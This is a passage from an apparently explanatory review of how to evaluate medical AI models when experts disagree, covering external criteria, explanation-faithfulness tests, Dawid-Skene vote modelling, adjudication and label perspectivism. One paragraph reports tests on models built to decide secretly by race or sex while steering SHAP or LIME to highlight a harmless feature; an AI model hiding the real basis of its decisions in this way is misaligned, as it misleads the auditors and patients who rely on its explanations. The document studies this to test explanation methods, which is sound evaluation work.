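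Gennatas and colleagues came closer to a fair sample because they investigated every group beyond a set level of disagreement. Of the 12 disputes in the table, three probably came from the data, six probably came from the clinicians, and three are unclear. But these figures come from one hospital's database and 15 clinicians, and several of the groups overlap, so the 12 disputes amount to about four or five separate ones. To estimate a general rate, researchers would have to list the disagreements for many models before knowing which side was right, investigate all of them, and publish every result, including the ones they couldn't resolve.

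### How to investigate a single disagreement

Without a general rate, a developer has to examine each disagreement on its own evidence. In the children's pneumonia study, for example, the three physicians ranked immunodeficiency as the most important feature, while the model gave it very little importance. This disagreement has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can be true. It makes sense to start with the ones that are easiest to check.

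The developer should first look for a data error. They should read some of the original records and find out how the hospital fills in each field, especially what it enters when nobody has taken a measurement. A value that appears far too often, such as the blood-oxygen ratio of 332.6, is a warning sign. In the adult pneumonia data, 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that their heart rate was normal or nobody had measured it. If many children with immunodeficiency had no code for it, the model would have had little chance to learn its effect. In that case, correcting the records and retraining the model should remove most of the disagreement.

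To check for confounding, a researcher asks what else was different about the patients, such as their treatment, hospital or equipment. Liu and colleagues suspected that doctors already managed children with immunodeficiency more proactively. To test this, a researcher would record who received early treatment and compare children who were equally ill and had the same care. If immunodeficiency then predicted intensive care much more strongly, early treatment would explain its low ranking. Gennatas and colleagues similarly separated patients with a breathing tube from those without one. Testing the model at a hospital with different practices also helps, but a model can pass that test and still be using a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals too, so a model that used sex as a clue to COVID-19 might keep working wherever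 the disease was more common in one sex.

The disagreement may also be an artifact of the explanation method. To check, the developer can change only immunodeficiency in a set of records and see how far the predictions move, just as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers. Ranking features by their average absolute SHAP value can understate the effect of rare ones. For example, if 2 percent of children have immunodeficiency and it raises the predicted risk by 20 points in a model that adds up the effects of its features, its average is about 0.8, because it makes almost no difference to the other 98 percent. A feature that half of the children have, and that raises the risk by only 2 points, averages 1.0 and ranks higher. A physician who ranks immunodeficiency first would then appear to disagree with the model, even though both treat it as a major danger for every child who has it.

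The physicians may also have been wrong. Before concluding that, the researcher should check that they understood the question, since the 12 hours on a ventilator seem to have confused the clinicians in Digitale and colleagues' study. The researcher then has to compare the physicians' judgments with outcomes that those judgments didn't influence. If children with immunodeficiency did no worse than equally ill children who received the same care, the physicians probably overrated its risk. Studies of other patients can add support, as they did for urea nitrogen. Where doctors differ in how readily they test or treat, the researcher may be able to use those differences as Mullainathan and Obermeyer used hospital shifts.

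Showing that a model has made a real discovery requires positive evidence, because a model cleared of known faults may still have unknown ones. The pattern should hold for new patients in other places, preferably patients whose data someone else collected. Researchers should also be able to say what the feature is and measure it without the model, which Beck and colleagues could do for the stroma but nobody has yet done for the painful knees. To show that a feature causes the outcome and doesn't just predict it, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the outcome changes, or find a situation in which the feature changed by chance. Many disagreements will lack such evidence, and the developer should report those as unresolved instead of favoring whichever side seems more trustworthy.

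## What can be used alongside expert agreement, or in its place?

Developers can't investigate every disagreement, so they also need tests they can run on a whole model. The right test depends on whether they want to check that the predictions are right, that the explanation is faithful, or that the features matter to patients.

### Checking predictions against what happened

The most direct way to test a prediction is to compare it with an external criterion, meaning evidence of the right answer that doesn't depend on expert opinion. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a calculator that estimates the risks of surgery from 21 facts about the patient. Its developers used records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, which showed who had died, so they could check the predictions without asking surgeons to judge them.

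An external criterion can also reveal mistakes that experts and models share. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines skin images that both neural networks and dermatologists tend to get wrong. The dermatologists' agreement with the correct labels (kappa) was 0.61 on ordinary images but 0.08 on these difficult ones. Their agreement with each other fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275, so a study that scored a network against their shared opinion could have missed many of its errors.

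Most external criteria still depend partly on expert judgment. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) notes that opinion and practice within a field determine what counts as the reference standard. Pathologists have to interpret biopsies, for example, and they sometimes contradict their own earlier readings. In endometriosis, where tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, scans, surgeons' reports and tissue samples often conflict for the same patient. *The problem with the ‘truth’* recommends recording a probability of disease instead of a yes or no.

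Another difficulty is that doctors don't test everyone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and that a model flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. It catches 80 percent of cancers and clears 90 percent of healthy patients. If doctors biopsy 90 percent of the flagged patients but only 10 percent of the others, they find 72 cancers that the model flagged and 2 that it missed, so it seems to catch 97 percent of cancers. They also biopsy 81 healthy patients whom it flagged and 81 whom it cleared, so it seems to clear only half of healthy patients.

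If the doctors chose the unflagged patients at random, a researcher can correct both figures by counting each of those patients as ten and each flagged patient as 1.11. If the doctors chose the unflagged patients who looked most ill, this correction would overstate the number of missed cancers.

Treatment can change the outcome a model predicted. If a model warns about 100 patients, 60 of whom would get worse without treatment, and treatment saves half of the 60, only 30 get worse. The model then seems to have been wrong about 70 patients instead of 40. Treatment can also distort what a model learns, as in the 1990s pneumonia project, where it made asthma look protective. Researchers can reduce the problem by running a model silently before a hospital starts using it, so that its warnings don't affect care, but doctors will still treat the patients they are worried about. Withholding some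 warnings at random would show whether the warnings help patients, which is a different question from whether they are accurate.

Some outcomes also take years to observe. Testing a model that predicts ten-year survival takes ten years of follow-up, and by then both the treatments and the model will have changed. Researchers can instead test the model on old records, which describe old treatments, or use an early sign such as a shrinking tumor, but they then need evidence that the sign predicts survival.

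Experiments avoid most of these difficulties. If a model predicts which chemicals kill a bacterium, a laboratory can test a random sample of chemicals, including some the model predicted would not work, and get results within days.

Free text usually has no outcome to check, but researchers can plant errors in it. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight designs for AI judges, models that grade another AI system's output. The judges were good at detecting added or altered facts in medical notes, but when a fact had been removed, they were little better than chance at telling the damaged note from the intact one. A hospital that replaced its clinical reviewers with such a judge could easily overlook a missing instruction to seek emergency care.

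### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

In a deletion test, a researcher removes features in the order the explanation ranks them, starting with the most important, and measures how quickly the prediction changes. It should change faster than when the researcher removes features at random. For example, the child with pneumonia had a predicted risk of 50 percent with low blood pressure and heart disease, 20 percent without the low blood pressure, and 30 percent without the heart disease. An explanation that ranks blood pressure first therefore passes, even if pediatricians disagree with the ranking.

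Most models need a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing its value, perhaps with an average. In a perturbation test, the researcher changes the value instead. Either method can produce an input unlike anything the model has seen. For example, replacing a two-year-old's weight with the average for all patients might create a record of a toddler who weighs 30 kilograms. If the prediction changes, weight may be important, or the model may behave erratically on unrealistic records. Retraining the model without the feature avoids such records, but the retrained model may rely on other features that carry the same information, so the result no longer describes the original model.

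In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking whether an explanation changes when the model does. They took trained image-recognition networks, replaced the learned numbers with random ones, and compared the explanation heatmaps from before and after. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so the heatmaps should have changed a lot. Some popular methods produced nearly the same heatmaps, apparently because they mostly traced the outlines of objects. A radiologist might find such an outline convincing even if the network had learned nothing. Passing this check doesn't prove that a method is faithful, though, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong.

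Researchers can also create artificial data in which a known feature determines the answer, as Jin and colleagues did with tumor shapes. They then have to confirm that the model uses that feature, since it may have learned to reach the same answers another way. A method that succeeds on simple shapes may still fail on real scans.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for tests of explanations that cover a single prediction:

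- Local contextualization: the test should allow the best explanation to differ from one case to another.
- Model relativism: it should allow the best explanation to change when the model changes.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score of an explanation for a realistic case should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic ones.

The standard for judging an explanation should depend on the patient and the model, but a fixed expert ranking stays the same for all of them. Even comparing an explanation with the model's own weights can be too crude. Rawal and colleagues describe a model that gives two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Tests that compare only signs and order would give the same score to an explanation with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 as to one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98.

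Perturbation tests violate the third principle, as another of their examples shows. A model answers yes whenever the first feature is above zero and ignores the second. When both features equal 2, small changes to either leave the answer at yes, so the test gives the right and the wrong explanation the same score of zero. Larger changes to the first feature can flip the answer, but they are more likely to create cases that never occur in the data.

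An alternative, AXE, uses only real cases. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases most similar to the explained case on those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for that case. In the example, the model predicts yes for every case with a similar first feature, but its predictions are mixed for cases with a similar second feature.

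AXE was tested on models that secretly decided by race or sex but were built to make SHAP or LIME highlight a harmless feature instead. LIME explains a decision by fitting a simple model around each case. In all ten tests, AXE scored the accurate explanation above the false ones. A method that perturbed the most important feature failed in three of the tests, and one that perturbed the unimportant features failed in seven.

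AXE also has a weakness, which is that it measures whether features predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. Suppose a model diagnoses left bundle branch block from the width of the QRS complex. An explanation that names the shape of the T wave could still score well, because T-wave shape is closely correlated with QRS width. Changing only the T wave would expose the mistake, but the resulting ECG would be unrealistic. The two kinds of test fail in different ways, so it makes sense to run both.

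### What only causal evidence can show

These tests change a number in the patient's record, not the patient, so they can't show whether the feature causes the outcome. It is easier to show that a feature helps predict the outcome. A researcher can train the model with and without the feature and compare the results on new patients.

People with high levels of HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so a model may well use HDL to predict them, and cardiologists would probably approve. But in a trial of nearly 16,000 patients that Gregory Schwartz and colleagues published in 2012, a drug that raised HDL by about a third had no detectable effect on the risk of further heart trouble. So although HDL is useful for prediction, it appears to be a poor target for treatment, at least with that drug.

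A trial can show this because it assigns the drug at random. People with naturally high HDL may also smoke less or exercise more, but two large groups chosen at random should be similar in everything except the treatment. Many features, such as immunodeficiency in children, can't be assigned at random. For these, researchers have to adjust for other differences between patients, which can't remove differences that nobody recorded, or look for chance events, such as which hospital shift a patient arrived on.

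How much of this evidence a developer needs depends on how people will use the model. If a hospital uses it to decide which patients to watch more closely, the model has to predict well for that hospital's patients. Deciding what to change about a patient, such as their HDL level, requires evidence about causes, which cardiologists' agreement that HDL matters wouldn't provide.

### Estimating error rates from votes alone

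When researchers have no external criterion, they usually still rely on experts, but they can do more than count votes. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each expert's error rates and the likely right answers together. The method gives each expert a separate error rate for each right answer, because a doctor might rarely miss pneumonia but often diagnose it in patients who don't have it.

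The method alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out as formulas. The first treats the current error rates as correct and calculates, for each case,

chance of an answer ∝ how common the answer is × each expert's chance of voting as they did if it were right.

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The second step treats these chances as correct and recalculates the error rates. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

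Suppose three doctors, A, B and C, each judge whether 100 X-rays show pneumonia. They all agree on 60, C alone dissents on 24, B alone on 10 and A alone on 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the majority sees pneumonia in exactly half of the X-rays in each group, which makes each doctor's false positive and false negative rates equal.

The calculation can start from the majority vote. A agrees with the majority on 94 X-rays, B on 90 and C on 76, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 94, 90 and 76 percent. On the six X-rays where A dissents, the weight for the majority is 0.90 × 0.76 × 0.06 = 0.041, and the weight for A is 0.94 × 0.10 × 0.24 = 0.023. The majority therefore has a 64.5 percent chance of being right, and each of these X-rays counts as 0.645 of a mistake by A rather than a whole one. The new counts change the doctors' estimated accuracy, which changes the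 chances again.

| Votes | X-rays | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance after the numbers settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 60 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C dissents | 24 | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| B dissents | 10 | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| A dissents | 6 | 64.5% | 40.5% |

The final estimates of accuracy are 96 percent for A, 87 percent for B and 72 percent for C. A's vote now outweighs the other two combined, because A agrees with each colleague more often than the colleagues agree with each other. The method therefore follows A every time in this example, without anyone having to know in advance that A was the best.

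*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that yes-or-no votes from three experts are enough to estimate each expert's two error rates and how common the condition is, if each expert is informative and their errors are independent. That makes seven unknowns. Three experts can produce eight patterns of votes, and because the frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100 percent, they supply seven separate facts. Two experts would supply only three facts about five unknowns.

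Researchers still can't tell from the votes whether the experts are usually right or usually wrong, because the votes would look the same if every right answer were the opposite. They normally assume that experts are right more often than not. *BayesPath* (2026), which uses the method to estimate an AI program's errors in naming organs on tissue slides, starts from a separate guess about each slide.

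Shared errors do more damage. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that in models like this, a reliable judge is one who agrees with the consensus. Suppose that A is right on 90 percent of X-rays, while B and C trained together and always give the same answer, which is right 80 percent of the time. If A's errors are unrelated to theirs, A will disagree with them on 26 of 100 X-rays. The method would rate B and C as perfect and A as right only 74 percent of the time. It would reject A's answer on all 26 disputed X-rays, although A is right about 18 of them.

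*Crowdsourcing Without People* (2025) compares the assumption that errors are independent to a similar assumption, used in another statistical method, that is rarely true but often works well in practice. Assuming independence may do little harm when errors are only slightly related. Including some X-rays whose answers are known from other tests would help to show when the errors are closely related.

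The method also assumes that every case has one right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applies it to people's ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. The method estimated that raters recognized unsafe conversations 78 to 83 percent of the time but safe ones only 50 to 61 percent. Many raters may have understood the task but held a stricter standard of safety, which the method counts as error.

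### Settling disagreements by discussion

Adjudication means settling a disagreement by discussion or by asking another expert to decide. For *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018), groups of doctors discussed medical images until they reached a consensus. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of bone marrow cancer records, a senior hematologist decided whenever two annotators disagreed. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a longer process, in which a senior expert settles most disputes, a larger group handles those that persist, and a majority vote is the last resort.

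Discussion lets experts share evidence that no formula can recover from their votes. A doctor who has noticed a faint shadow on a scan can point to it, and the others may then see it too. But they may also agree with her because she runs the department. If two of three experts always defer to the third, the panel is only as accurate as that one person, even though the record shows a unanimous decision.

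Several precautions make deference less likely or easier to spot. The experts should write down their answers separately before any discussion, and the researchers should keep those answers. In the Delphi method, experts exchange opinions over several rounds, usually without names, so that the argument matters more than who made it. A second panel can judge some of the same cases. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on finding errors in chatbots' medical answers, notes that people often treat adjudication as final and do it only once. The study had two adjudicators judge some of the same passages to see whether they agreed.

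Adjudicators normally see only the disputed cases. In the myeloma study, any answer that both annotators gave entered the reference standard without further review, so a mistake they shared would have stayed in it. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that reviewers also check a random sample of the cases where annotators agreed.

### Scoring a model when the answer is uncertain

Discussion among experts can't settle a diagnosis if the photograph doesn't show enough to make one. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this inherent uncertainty from annotation uncertainty, which comes from experts' mistakes, inexperience or poor tools. Hiring more experts or training them better reduces only annotation uncertainty.

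One study examined models that name a skin condition from three photographs, choosing among 419 possibilities. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions for each patient. The usual way to combine such rankings gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place, then treats the condition with the most points as the right answer.

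Six dermatologists looked at a dark red lesion. Five of them listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Hemangioma still scores slightly higher, 3.5 points to 3.3 if tied conditions get full points, because the dermatologists tended to rank it higher. Two models each named three conditions. The usual method would mark both models correct because both included hemangioma, even though only model B included melanoma.

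Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate many sets of probabilities for the conditions, all reasonably consistent with the dermatologists' lists. They counted how often the most probable condition was among the three that each model had named. Model B scored 1.00 and model A 0.70, or 0.99 and 0.52 with a second statistical model. A model therefore loses points for leaving out a possible melanoma, even though melanoma narrowly missed first place.

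In at least a quarter of the cases in the dataset, the right answer was clearly uncertain. Accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favorable of 1,000 generated answer keys, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. The usual method typically overestimated accuracy and gave no such range. When a model had to name all two or three of the most probable conditions, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the models changed.

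Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk still left many cases uncertain. This makes a figure such as "accuracy on high-risk cases" hard to interpret, because nobody can say exactly which cases are high-risk.

Two dermatologists informally discussed some of the most disputed cases with the researchers and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images. The method can't reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The researchers also have to choose how much to trust the dermatologists, so they report results for a range of trust levels. The calculation assumes the dermatologists judge independently, so a mistake most of them share would make the answer look more certain than it is. The calculation also can't show whether the red lesion was a melanoma, which a biopsy could.

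### Comparing a model's distance from experts with their distance from one another

A simpler approach is to divide the model's agreement with experts by the experts' agreement with one another. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) do this with two measures, relative precision and relative recall of algorithmic diagnostics (RPAD and RRAD). Seven resident physicians and eight language models read 360 conversations between a patient and a doctor and gave three diagnoses for each conversation.

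To compare two lists of diagnoses, precision counts the share of all possible pairs, one diagnosis from each list, that match. Recall is the share of conversations in which the lists have at least one diagnosis in common. In their strictest form, both measures are

relative score = average agreement between the model and each expert / average agreement between pairs of experts.

For example, if a model and a physician share a diagnosis in 58 percent of conversations on average, and two physicians share one in 50 percent, RRAD is 58/50, or 1.16. A score above 1 means that the model agrees with the physicians more often, on average, than they agree with one another.

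| Model | RPAD, one diagnosis | RRAD, three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Llama-405B | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The most lenient form of the test divides the model's highest agreement with any physician by the lowest agreement between any two physicians. Seven physicians make 21 pairs, and a single pair with unusually low agreement can make this test very easy to pass. All eight models passed it on precision, and six passed it on recall. A "hardness" setting from 0 to 1 blends the lenient and strict forms.

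These measures keep a model's score from depending on which physician the researchers happened to choose, but they don't test whether anyone's diagnosis is right. The earlier experts, for example, often made the same mistakes on hard questions and agreed with each other 91.6 percent of the time. A perfect model would get a relative score of 0.94 (86/91.6) and fail, while a model that made every popular mistake would get 1.03 (94/91.6) and pass.

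Kopanichuk and colleagues could have tested for this, at least in part, by comparing diagnoses with known diseases, because half of the conversations were role-plays in which one expert played a patient with a scripted disease and the other tried to identify it. But the article reports only agreement. The measured agreement also depends on a program that checks whether two diagnoses match. The program was usually right, but one of its example matches pairs pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, with interstitial cystitis, a painful bladder condition.

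### Keeping every label

The methods so far aim to compare a model with a single standard, even if an uncertain one. Perspectivists argue that researchers should often keep the disagreement instead. Aroyo and Welty reject the ideal of one correct label for each example in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They argue that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative" and closely tied to agreement. In their theory of "crowd truth", the spread of many people's answers represents the range of reasonable interpretations.

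*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) describes a weak and a strong form of perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect many labels and then combine them, for instance by giving more reliable people more weight. In the strong form, they keep all the labels for training and testing. The simplest way is to include a case several times, once with each label it received.

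They argue that keeping every label helps in medicine too. Majority voting can reject the right answer when a case is so hard that most people get it wrong and the real experts are a minority. (In the Glasgow study, a majority vote of all 11 consultants gave a weaker model than a vote of the more consistent ones.) Keeping every label also preserves the views of people who would be intimidated in a group discussion, and shows which cases are borderline. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, warn of a "consensus trap", in which researchers dismiss disagreement as technical noise.

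Basile and colleagues acknowledge that with this approach researchers need more people, at least 12 for a yes-or-no question if they want clear majorities, and lose the single answer that makes a model easy to score.

A more basic objection is that some disputes have a right answer. A doctor who misreads a scan doesn't change whether the artery is blocked. Aroyo and Welty's claim about truth outside mathematics goes much too far, although their examples come from interpreting sentences, where several readings can be reasonable. Low agreement doesn't show that a question is subjective. Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of only 0.29 for detecting ischemia, a shortage of blood, from recordings of brain activity, but whether a patient's brain is short of blood is a question of fact.

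Keeping all the labels can still help show how hard such cases were, but a model shouldn't get credit for matching the mistaken ones. Basile and colleagues accept that some labels come from error or inattention, and say that separating these from real differences of view is an open problem. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which studies how people interpret unstated links between parts of a text, makes the same point and tries to estimate how much of the variation comes from each.

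### Deciding which kind of dispute it is

Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each criterion whether to resolve disagreement or preserve it. If clinicians disagree about whether a medical note kept the instruction to seek emergency care, at least one of them has made an error, and adjudication should settle it. But clinicians can have good reasons to disagree about whether a note is complete enough. In that case, researchers should keep the individual judgments and report whether the model falls within their range, and where.

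Checking that a model's score falls within the range of experts' scores is a weak test if the range is wide. When one psychiatrist scores a response 2 out of 5 and another scores it 4, a model passes if it scores the response 2, 3 or 4. Reporting where the model falls in the range is more useful, because it shows a clinic whose standard the model follows.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) similarly distinguishes questions with verifiable answers from questions of evaluation, but concedes that the boundary is poorly defined. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates failure to follow instructions from the causes of disagreement already described (unclear standards, missing information and different values). Retraining the experts helps only if they didn't follow the instructions, although managers often treat all low agreement as error. A researcher can usually tell the causes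 apart by asking the experts for their reasons and checking what information would change their minds. For example, if a biopsy result would settle the disagreement, the experts disagree about a fact.

The table shows which test of a model's predictions suits each situation. A dispute may be partly about facts and partly about values, in which case it needs the tests for both.

| External criterion | Experts disagree about a fact | Experts disagree about values |
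|---|---|---|
| Available | Score predictions against it, and test a random sample of unflagged cases | Use it to count missed cases and false alarms, and report them separately so that readers can weigh them |
| Delayed | Test on older records now, store new predictions, and check them when the outcomes arrive | Keep each expert's judgment now, and update the factual part when the outcomes arrive |
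| Absent | Collect independent answers, then use adjudication or Dawid and Skene's method, with some planted cases; if information is missing, score against a range of plausible answers | Keep all the labels, and report how closely the model matches each point of view |
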